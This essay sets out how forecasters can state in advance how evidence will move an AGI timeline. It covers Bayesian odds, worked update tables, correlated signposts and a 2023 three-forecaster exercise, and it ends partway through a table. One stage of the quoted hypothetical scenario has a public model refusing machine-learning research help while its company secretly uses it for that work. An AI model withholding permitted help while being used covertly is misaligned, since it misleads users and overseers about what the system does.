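# Stating in Advance How Evidence Will Change an AI Timeline Forecast

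## Timeline forecasts, likelihood ratios and advance commitments

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though forecasters define it in different ways and some prefer to forecast a related milestone. A careful forecaster assigns a probability to every possible date, and some to the possibility that AGI never arrives. People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which is normally the median of this distribution, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two people with the same median can still disagree widely if one spreads the probability over a century and the other puts most of it within five years.

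An update rule states in advance how evidence will change a forecast. The forecaster names an observable event, called a signpost, and gives the probability of AGI by some date if the event happens and if it does not. The practice resembles preregistration in science, where researchers lodge a dated plan of their predictions and analysis before they see the data. In a 2023 exchange, three forecasters tried something close to an update rule for AI, putting numbers on six stages of progress.

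### How far apart the forecasters stand

The widest gaps between AI timeline forecasts in 2026 were decades long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. The definition of AGI was demanding: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters,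 people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, said 2047.

Readers easily miss the condition in that forecast. Multiplying through by 80% gives a probability of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so that the point of even odds lies some years after the headline date. (The multiplication is rough, since the middle answer to one question and the middle answer to the other need not come from the same expert.)

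About 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has shorter timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

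Some of this spread comes from people dating different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that a "timeline" may refer to, including a system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. But much of the disagreement remains even when people use the same definition. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the AI Futures forecast for that year is unlikely to come true. People usually call timelines short when the median is a few years away and long when it is decades away.

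### How an observation moves a forecast

Let A be the claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2039, and E some observation. P(A | E) stands for the probability of A given E. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

and, for the denial of A,

P(not A | E) = P(E | not A) × P(not A) / P(E).

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(E), the quantity hardest to estimate, and leaves

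P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = P(A) / P(not A) × P(E | A) / P(E | not A).

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior odds, after the observation, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

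Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability of AGI by 2039, about the same as the expert panel's. Her prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. She then sees something three times as probable if AGI is coming by 2039 as it is otherwise. Her posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 69%.

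An observation can shock a forecaster and still give no reason to move, if it would have been just as shocking on either hypothesis. This was the central issue in the argument of November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up research at that AI company. Lifland and colleagues say METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and they call the report the biggest single source of their revision. Tadepalli answers that many people with long timelines never doubted that AI could automate AI research. They doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that matches experts in every field, because progress in other fields may wait on data that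 is slow to collect. For them, METR's finding is about as probable whether AGI is near or far, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their forecast should stay about where it was.

An update rule also covers what happens if the signpost never appears. Suppose our forecaster's signpost is that, by the end of 2027, an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert a month. She thinks this has a 60% chance if AGI is coming by 2039 and a 20% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, sorted by these probabilities.

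| | Signpost reached | Signpost not reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2039 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No AGI by 2039 | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Share with AGI by 2039 | 43% | 11% | 20% |

If the signpost arrives she goes to 43%, and if it does not she must go down to 11%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes to 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is the 20% she began with. No choice of numbers could have produced anything else, because

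P(A) = P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)

holds for any coherent set of probabilities. Her expected posterior equals her prior. A forecaster who would become more confident on seeing the signpost must therefore become less confident on failing to see it, unless she was already certain which would happen. Anyone who announces an upward move and leaves out the downward one has announced half a rule, and if the intention really is to stay put on failure, the numbers contradict each other.

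The rise on success times the probability of success must equal the fall on failure times the probability of failure, so an unlikely signpost raises a forecast more if it is met than it lowers it if it is not. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 even the most aggressive of their model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. At exactly 4%, a rule that raised some probability by 30 points on success would have to lower it by only 1.25 points on failure. The likelihood ratio for success does not determine the size of the fall by itself. If our forecaster had given her signpost 90% and 30% instead of 60% and 20%, the ratio would still be 3 and success would still raise her probability to 43%, but failure would lower it to about 3%.

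*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, records a fall of this kind. Unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible beforehand, and when it did not happen, the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028 fell. The post grants a reasonable case that the year's steady trend raised the chance of automation by 2033, because a steady trend is safer to extrapolate, but it judges the evidence for lowering that chance stronger. One observation can thus push different parts of a distribution in opposite directions, so a rule for updating has to specify the date it applies to.

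The principle also gives grounds to criticize people who shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026. Mowshowitz asks what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, given what the AI companies were already disclosing about their pace. Anyone who thought such a finding likely should already have shortened their timeline by most of that amount. In Mowshowitz's view, evidence from earlier months had already justified many of the revisions.

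### Predictions, bets, remarks and rules

Forecasters commit themselves in several ways, and only one of them fixes how a timeline will move.

A prediction attaches a probability or a quantity to something observable. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the panel had forecast for the end of the year. These forecasts don't determine how much earlier the panel's members should then have dated AGI, because nobody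 had asked them for their AGI dates conditional on the result.

Predictions are easier to score when they come with a fixed condition for failure. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* counts Anthropic's forecast as clearly falsified if, by the start of July 2027, AIs are plainly incapable of any of a list of feats that includes automating nearly all AI research. Lunt, a sceptic, expects in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that AI will be "still not meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year, and published the forecast because gloating over an unregistered one would not count. Neither prediction commits its author to a particular new date for AGI if it fails.

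A bet gives a forecaster money to lose if a prediction fails. Suppose a critic puts up $300 against a forecaster's $100 that employment in knowledge work will not have fallen 5% by the end of 2027. The forecaster gains on average only if the fall has a better than 25% chance, so accepting is some evidence of sincerity. But the bet only reveals a belief about employment. A forecaster might give AGI by 2027 a 25% chance and still refuse the bet, expecting employers to take years to replace anyone, and one who loses and pays may keep the same timeline as before.

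In other remarks, speakers say what would change their minds, which at least links an event to a belief. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people worried about AI catastrophe should pause and seriously reconsider that focus if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". Valentine compares the post to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share once its price falls to a set level, but admits to not knowing how to define the condition precisely. To "seriously reconsider" could also end in any probability at all. Such a remark can identify a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute, without showing how far the answer would move their forecast.

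A full update rule supplies the missing parts. The forecaster in the worked example could write, "If by 31 December 2027 METR credits any model with an 80% time horizon of one working month, my probability of AGI by the end of 2039 will rise from 20% to 43%; otherwise it will fall to 11%." This rule includes a signpost, a deadline, a judge, a prior and two posteriors. Other people can check the arithmetic and work out that she gives the signpost a 28% chance of being reached, which is a prediction they could bet on.

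### What an early statement protects, and what it costs

The observation is usually public, but the likelihoods are known only to the forecaster, and once the result is in, it is easy to feel that one's own view had made it likely all along. If forecasters with short and long timelines both do this, every likelihood ratio drifts towards 1 and nobody has to update. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an essay by a writer with long timelines, makes the right kind of comparison. The writer sees no AGI reshaping the world, finds chatbots of little use, and notes that this would not have been the central prediction of a model that assumed short timelines. But the writer decided what that model would have predicted after seeing the outcome. A forecaster with short timelines can reply that their view never implied useful chatbots by then, and without a dated statement from either of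 them, they have no way to settle the disagreement.

Disputes over METR's report have the same weakness. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed its findings, but after some reflection gave reasons to discount them. Anthropic had probably expanded the computing power it uses for experiments, which would account for some of the acceleration without any help from AI. In informal polls, its staff reported working as much as 12 times faster, whereas answers to a survey at OpenAI, another leading developer, imply a figure closer to 1.3 times. These are serious arguments, and each makes the observed acceleration more probable in a world where AI contributes less. But nobody can now establish how much weight Tadepalli, or those who found the report alarming, would have given these arguments the day before it came out.

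Forecasters who give numbers and dates can later check them against events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts this way and found nearly all of them too slow, superforecasters' most of all. Todd's own March 2025 figures for what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026 were also too slow, which he could hardly have known if he had only remembered being bullish.

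The objection to committing early is that forecasters know less when they write the rule than when they apply it, partly because they are still learning how to interpret the signpost. Hardly anyone could have written a good rule in advance for METR's report, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An observation to which a model assigned less than 4% probability also casts doubt on the model, and Lifland and colleagues spent part of their November post looking for errors in theirs. If they had committed in August to follow whatever the model implied, they would have been trusting it when they had most reason to doubt it.

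Yet a forecaster who is free to revise can also move the goalposts, and outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's software engineers from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Holding him to the older figure would have meant ignoring what he had learned from using the model. But because he published the change and his reason for it, readers who think one impressive model doesn't justify cutting the requirement by two thirds can dispute that judgment.

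## Writing an update rule for an arrival date

The rule in the earlier example updates only the probability of AGI by the end of 2039. A timeline spreads probability over many dates, and one observation may raise the probability of some and lower that of others, so a full rule has to cover them all. Bayes' rule still applies. The forecaster divides the future into non-overlapping periods that together cover every possibility, gives each a prior, and writes down how probable the signpost is if AGI arrives in that period. She then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 100%, which gives her posteriors.

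### One signpost and four periods

A second forecaster has a shorter timeline than the first. She gives a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2028, 25% to 2029–2032, 25% to 2033–2045, and 30% to some later date or never. Her signpost is the same as before, an 80% time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027. If AGI is coming by the end of 2028, she thinks the signpost is 80% likely to be met, because a system about to do nearly all cognitive work should manage long coding tasks a year earlier. For the later periods, she gives 50%, 25% and 15%. The last figure is above zero because AI could become very good at software and stay poor at much else for decades.

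| AGI arrives | Prior | Signpost reached: likelihood | Product | Posterior | Not reached: likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 41% | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 32% | 50% | 12.5% | 21% |
| 2033–2045 | 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 16% | 75% | 18.75% | 31% |
| Later or never | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 11% | 85% | 25.5% | 42% |
| Total | 100% | | 39.25% | 100% | | 60.75% | 100% |

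The products for success add up to 39.25%, which is her probability that the signpost will be reached. Dividing 16 by 39.25 gives the 41% at the top of the success column, and the same method gives the other posteriors (the failure column adds up to 101 because of rounding). As a check, the average of the two posteriors for each period, weighted by the chances of success and failure, should equal the prior, as it did for the single probability in the earlier example. For AGI by 2028, the average is 0.3925 × 40.8% + 0.6075 × 6.6%, or 20%. For 2033–2045, it is 0.3925 × 15.9% + 0.6075 × 30.9%, or 25%. The other rows also match their priors.

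If she spreads the probability evenly within each period, her median starts in 2035. It moves to 2030 if the signpost is reached and to 2042 if it is not.

Reaching the signpost raises a period's probability only if that period's likelihood is above the overall 39%. The likelihood for 2029–2032 is not far above that, so its probability moves only from 25% to 32% if the signpost is reached, or to 21% if it isn't. Had she put the likelihood at 35%, reaching the signpost would have made AGI in those years slightly less probable, because nearly all the gain would have gone to the period before.

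The last row needs care because it combines very different futures. The psychologist Ward Edwards faced the same problem in experiments for the US Air Force on how people combine evidence. He explained to his subjects that the likelihood of a report under a catch-all hypothesis depends on how probable each possibility inside it currently is (Edwards 1966, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*). Suppose 20 of our forecaster's 30 points belong to AGI after 2045, where she gives the signpost 18%, and 10 belong to "never", where she gives it 9%. The weighted average is her 15%. Someone who agreed with both likelihoods but put more weight on "never" would need a lower figure, and so would reach a different posterior. Splitting the row removes the problem but requires estimating one more number.

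### Signposts that repeat one another

Suppose a second organisation also tests the same model on month-long software tasks, and the model passes. If our forecaster multiplies by the same four likelihoods again, her probability of AGI by 2028 rises from 41% to 60%, and the other periods get 29%, 7% and 3%. A third such pass would raise the 2028 figure to 74%. But she has learned hardly anything since the first result, because anyone who knew that result would have expected the other two.

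The derivation in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) sets out the condition that she broke. Likelihoods of separate items may be multiplied only if the items are conditionally independent given the outcome. Here that means that within any one period, learning that the first signpost was reached would not change the probability of the second. When the condition fails, the chain rule of probability still holds. For a period T and signposts E₁ and E₂,

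P(E₁ and E₂ | T) = P(E₁ | T) × P(E₂ | E₁, T).

The last term is a conditional likelihood, the probability of reaching the second signpost if AGI arrives in that period and the first signpost has already been reached. If the second signpost simply repeats the first, this is 100% for every period, so the posterior stays at 41%. Two tests that partly overlap might have conditional likelihoods of 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Passing the second would then raise the probability of AGI by 2028 only to 43%, while failing it, which has about a 10% chance, would cut the probability to 21%. A signpost that mostly repeats another can therefore still be worth naming, because her forecast would change much more if the two disagreed.

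An analyst can multiply the likelihoods of two correlated events as they stand if the events are correlated only because the hypothesis makes both likely. In one of Edwards' examples, Russia cancels all military leave and recalls its diplomats from the United States, and these events tend to happen together only because a coming war would cause both. In another, a murder suspect is left-handed and the blow came from behind and to the left. The link between those facts has nothing to do with guilt, since left-handed people find it easier to strike from the left, and together the facts count for more than they would separately. Two AI signposts may be correlated merely because both become likely as AGI approaches, but they need conditional likelihoods if they also share a data set, a model or a skill.

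Many proposed signposts overlap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, advise governments to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest revising the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Since much AI research consists of writing software, a planner who has already revised after the software trigger should revise less after the research trigger than the likelihoods for that trigger alone would imply.

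The reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for shortening their timelines in April 2026 overlap even more. They switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon data, added newly tested models to it, and shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, partly because of the first two changes. A reader who treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would count one data series three times.

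A cruder remedy is to discount every item by the same amount. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this on an AI system that searched the web to answer forecasting questions. A language model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and Bayes' rule combined the ratings. The best version of the system did best when each likelihood ratio was raised to the power 0.35, so that a ratio of 4 counted as about 1.6. When the model wasn't told what earlier searches had found, the best power was 0.05, which amounts to ignoring almost all the evidence. A flat discount still gives some weight to repeated evidence. If our forecaster applied the 0.35 power to her second test alone, a pure repeat would raise her forecast from 41% to 48%, when it should stay at 41%.

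### Years without AGI, and signposts that come late

A year that ends without AGI is also an observation. Its likelihood is 0 if AGI was due that year and 1 if it was due later, so the forecaster removes the period that has passed and rescales the rest to total 100%. If 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, her 25%, 25% and 30% become 31%, 31% and 38%. Her probability of AGI by 2045 falls from 70% to 63%, but her probability for 2029–2032 rises.

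Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general pattern with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and if so it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. After one empty drawer the chance that it is in the desk at all is 7/9, after four it is 2/3, and after seven it is 1/3. Meanwhile the chance that it is in the next drawer climbs from 1/9 to 1/6 to 1/3. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on the same puzzle, makes this easy to see by adding two imaginary locked drawers to stand for everywhere else. Each empty drawer leaves the locked ones a larger share of those that remain. With n drawers and a starting chance L that the letter is in the desk, the chances after i empty drawers are

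in the desk: L(n − i) / (n − iL)

in the next drawer: L / (n − iL).

In one example, a geneticist was waiting for a call that his dean might make between ten and eleven. By half past ten he was right to think the call less likely to come, and also right to be more nervous about starting work that it would interrupt. Similarly, a forecaster who says each year that AGI has become less likely by 2045 and more likely in the next few years may be coherent.

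The chance for the coming year doesn't always rise, however. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated the attempt to build AGI as a series of trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the simplest case, in which every calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses f, the chance of success in the first year of the effort, and v, a number of "virtual successes" that controls how fast failure lowers the estimate. After n failed years the chance for the next one is

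v / (v/f + n).

If f is 1 in 100, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance to 0.59% when v is 1 and to 0.42% when v is one half. Failure here is evidence that the task is hard. In the desk example, a failed search also leaves fewer places to look.

Both calculations remove the probability assigned to past years and rescale the rest, so they differ only in their starting distribution. Our forecaster may not have noticed that if she spreads probability evenly within each period and no AGI arrives, her probability of AGI in the coming year rises from 8% in 2029 to 10% in 2032, then drops to 3.5% in 2033. Unless she has a reason to expect such a sudden drop, she should use narrower periods or smooth the boundary between them.

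A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" at AGI isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That is a fair complaint about f, which nobody can observe. But any probability distribution over arrival dates already determines how much each year without AGI will change the forecast, so forecasters can't avoid that question by declining to choose a value for f.

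A signpost can also arrive after its deadline. Suppose AI first completes the month-long task in 2028 rather than 2027. Our forecaster has already moved to her failure column, with a median of 2042. Keeping that forecast would ignore the new result, but switching to the success column would ignore the delay. She can prepare for this by splitting failure into two outcomes in advance, so that late completion has its own likelihood. Each cell below gives the likelihood she assigns and, after the arrow, the posterior it produces.

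| AGI arrives | Prior | Reached by end of 2027 | Reached during 2028 | Not reached by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 20% | 80% → 41% | 15% → 14% | 5% → 3% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 50% → 32% | 30% → 35% | 20% → 13% |
| 2033–2045 | 25% | 25% → 16% | 25% → 29% | 50% → 32% |
| Later or never | 30% | 15% → 11% | 15% → 21% | 70% → 53% |

A signpost reached a year late cuts her probability of AGI by 2028 from 20% to 14%, but it also brings her median forward, from 2035 to early 2033. The late signpost is bad news for the shortest timelines and good news for the middle ones. (She must also strike out whatever time has passed without AGI.)

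How much a missed deadline should change the forecast depends on who set the deadline. Todd found that things AI company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Someone using a leader's prediction as a signpost should therefore assume a good chance that it comes true in the year after its deadline, even if AGI is coming soon.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each quantitative prediction in their scenario with events. They concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further.

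This method counts partial progress toward milestones, which a yes-or-no signpost ignores. But it assumes the scenario's path is right and varies only the speed, so however late the milestones run, it can never raise the probability that AGI needs something the scenario left out. The result also depends on how they averaged. Taking the mean over single predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though they considered this a worse guide. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the same scenario, which a single slowdown multiplier would have missed.

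### Where the numbers come from

A forecaster has to judge for herself how likely a given benchmark is to be beaten by 2027 if AGI arrives in 2040, since she can't look that probability up. She can estimate the likelihoods and calculate the posteriors, estimate the posteriors directly, or imagine results and work backwards to the prior.

Edwards' experiments favoured asking people for likelihoods rather than revised odds. He trained 34 students in the politics of a fictional 1975 and showed them sequences of 60 reports from spies, radar and satellites. Some students estimated only how much more probable each report was if a particular war was about to start than if peace would continue, and a computer multiplied the ratios. Others revised the overall odds of war themselves. The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but differed greatly in how far it shifted the odds. When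 the computer reached odds of 99 to 1 for war, the students revising the odds themselves reached only about 4 to 1.

The wars were fictional, so these figures show how bold each group's estimates were but not which group was right. His colleague Lawrence Phillips ran a smaller experiment in which the correct odds could be calculated. The computer's odds were roughly comparable with the correct ones, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, and people's direct estimates of the odds were much worse.

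Likelihoods can be hard to judge directly. Edwards and his team first tried to estimate the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but gave up because irrelevant details affected the estimates more than anything else did. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied flowers is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, whatever is about to happen. They switched to likelihood ratios, in which such details cancel. A forecaster judging a news story after the event should also use ratios. For a signpost named in advance, she needs the probabilities themselves, because they affect how far her estimate should fall if the signpost doesn't occur. These probabilities are much easier to judge when the signpost is a yes-or-no event with a fixed definition.

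She should also write the likelihoods before calculating how they change her forecast. Edwards let some subjects see the running total while they estimated ratios, and those subjects' final odds moved only about two thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as the odds of subjects who couldn't see it. The groups had only six and five people, but the temptation to adjust a ratio until the total looks right is easy to recognize.

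Murphy's AI forecasters gave the opposite result. On 80 questions, the likelihood method scored 65.7 on an index where constant guesses of 50% earn 50, against 70.4 for a system that revised its probability as it read. Starting probabilities with no search scored 63.1. Murphy had chosen the discount on the same questions, which should have favored the likelihood method. The studies differ in that Murphy tested language models rather than trained students and scored them against real outcomes. They also differ in a way that matters for AI timelines, because Edwards chose reports that were nearly unrelated to one another, while successive searches on one question turn up much the same material. Successive signposts of AI progress overlap in the same way, so estimating likelihoods may lose its advantage there unless the forecaster makes each one conditional on the earlier evidence.

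People who estimate posteriors directly tend to make two errors. The first is conservatism, which means updating too little. In an experiment that Edwards describes, subjects drew poker chips from a bag to judge which colour was in the majority, and gave probabilities of 80–90% when the evidence justified more than 99.99%. The second is base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior too little weight and usually leads to updating too much. Kopp (2025) notes that researchers have traditionally studied conservatism in abstract tasks and base-rate neglect in realistic ones, so the chip experiment may be a poor guide to how people revise a forecast about AGI. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* measured both errors in the same people and found no systematic relationship between them. Most subjects neglected the base rate, but they did so less when the experimenters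 stated the prior explicitly, which is a good reason to keep the prior column visible.

Direct posteriors can also contradict one another without looking odd. Suppose our forecaster had skipped the likelihoods and announced 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% if the signpost is reached, and 15%, 25%, 25% and 35% if it is not. Both sets add up to 100% and move in sensible directions. But each row, together with its prior, implies a probability that the signpost will be reached:

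(prior − posterior on failure) / (posterior on success − posterior on failure).

For AGI by 2028, this comes to 5/20, or 25%. For 2029–2032 it is 0/5, which means the signpost has no chance of being reached. No single probability fits all four rows, so she has to change something.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a third approach in 1950, which he called the device of imaginary results. It runs Bayes' rule in reverse, dividing posterior odds by the likelihood ratio to get prior odds. Held, Matthews and colleagues recount his example of extrasensory perception in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021). A subject guesses random digits, and a power that never fails would make each correct guess ten times as probable as luck would. Someone who would need 20 correct guesses in a row to think the power as likely as not has prior odds of 10⁻²⁰. If three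 would be enough, the prior odds are 10⁻³.

The device is most useful for very small probabilities, which people find hard to tell apart. Suppose someone puts AGI by 2028 at 0.1%, then sees a series of independent observations, each four times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. It would take five of them to bring that person to about even odds, since 4⁵ = 1,024. If the person would in fact reach even odds after two, their prior odds were 1 to 16, or about 6%. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) restates Good's principle as a requirement that every prior be interpretable as the result of a hypothetical past experiment, and Davidson's virtual successes are imaginary observations of this kind.

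Held and colleagues report an old complaint that working backwards lets people cheat by choosing whatever prior gives the conclusion they want. Doing the exercise and publishing the result before the signpost is due removes much of the opportunity to cheat. A more practical problem is that the imagined evidence also needs likelihoods. In *I need help*, a post about an exercise in E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook, the writer tries to work out a prior for Julius Caesar's existence. The probability of a missing tomb seemed possible to estimate, since the bodies of about 2 in 350 rulers had gone missing in the two dynasties the writer checked. But the writer had no idea how likely a reliable Arab historian would be to leave out a real Caesar. Good's guessing game avoids this problem because chance fixes the odds at one in ten, whereas no signpost for AGI has odds fixed in that way.

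A commenter on the post points out that people who neglect base rates will feel torn after less evidence than their true prior would require, so their small priors will come out too high. If a forecaster who said 0.1% finds the 6% above far too large, the exercise doesn't determine which number she should keep. She has to decide whether two such observations really would leave her undecided.

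## Three forecasters put numbers on six stages

In November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil spent three hours discussing in writing when AI would be able to do most human work. At the end, each said how much six successive events would change their forecast. Kokotajlo was then at OpenAI and later helped write *AI 2027*. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and Erdil at Epoch AI. Their forecasts were decades apart, although all three had already spent hundreds of hours on the question, as their host Oliver Habryka notes in *AI Timelines* (2023).

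Habryka asked the three forecasters when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, so that they would all be forecasting the same event. This milestone is close to AGI and leaves aside how quickly employers would adopt the systems. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

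### Why they started so far apart

Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same model. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train AGI and when a developer will have that much, and it treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Cotra drafted the original, and Tom Davidson extended it to cover AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo thought the requirement was lower than Cotra did, by a few factors of ten. Cotra agreed that the likely route was language models plus a lot of tinkering, but she expected to need bigger models and more tinkering because models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and at handling strange inputs. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had pictured.

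They also disagreed about how much delay to allow for. Hofstadter's law holds that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account, and Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for it. He replied that the law applies to forecasts built by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody halves the slope of a steady exponential trend to be safe. He could easily imagine AGI arriving in 2025 and had doubled the wait to reach 2027. He might be persuaded to add a few more years, but not fifteen.

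Erdil was unsure about the model itself. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think Davidson's version had captured all or most of what mattered. If so, he would roughly agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on the long timelines that seem reasonable for a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build.

Cotra doubted that argument would settle much between her and Kokotajlo. She said someone at 25% and someone at 50% differ by one bit of evidence, and that it is "easy to find one bit somewhere" but hard to argue about whether it really is one. (A bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Moving from 25% to 50% changes the odds from 1 to 3 to 1 to 1, which takes a ratio of 3, or about 1.6 bits.) Small differences of judgment, none worth a long dispute, can add up to a gap of that size.

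### The scenario and the answers

Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario that runs from the following winter to superintelligence in 2026, and asked what everyone's credence in "AGI by 2027" would be after each stage. He later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment to draw out how people would update, and that his own median was about a year later than its ending.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
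|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A lab releases a model better than GPT-4 that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid to late 2024 | The lab trains it as a general assistant, which people leave working in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
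| 4 | Mid to late 2025 | A model that keeps learning from its customers' tasks becomes a coworker to many millions of people | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next version does basically all the AI research inside its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Mid to late 2026 | Superintelligent AGI arrives, on any definition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stage 4 also includes claims that researchers at the leading labs are about twice as productive because they mostly oversee and debug the work of their AI assistant. In stage 5, the public version refuses to help with machine-learning research, but leaks reveal that the company uses the AI for such research.

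The three columns aren't independent. Kokotajlo posted his answers, which he called first-pass and unconfident, in the same message as the question. Cotra said she would wait for Erdil, and answered after seeing his figures and Kokotajlo's. Her figures fall between the other two until stage 5, and they might have been different if she hadn't seen theirs. Habryka suggested that a future version should have several people write scenarios in parallel and then forecast how they would update on one another's scenarios.

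Erdil's 6% is also hard to reconcile with what he had said about the model. If he gave the model a 50% chance of being right, and would agree with Cotra's 20% for AGI by 2027 if it was, his own forecast should have been at least 10%. His earlier remark was about remote jobs, and he may have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind by the time he answered. But starting at 10% would have put his odds at a ninth of Kokotajlo's, while 6% put them at about a sixteenth.

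### How much each stage was worth

Dividing a forecaster's odds after a stage by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio they were implicitly using. The stages overlap a good deal, but the forecasters gave each credence assuming that all the earlier stages had happened, so the ratios are already conditional and can be multiplied.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
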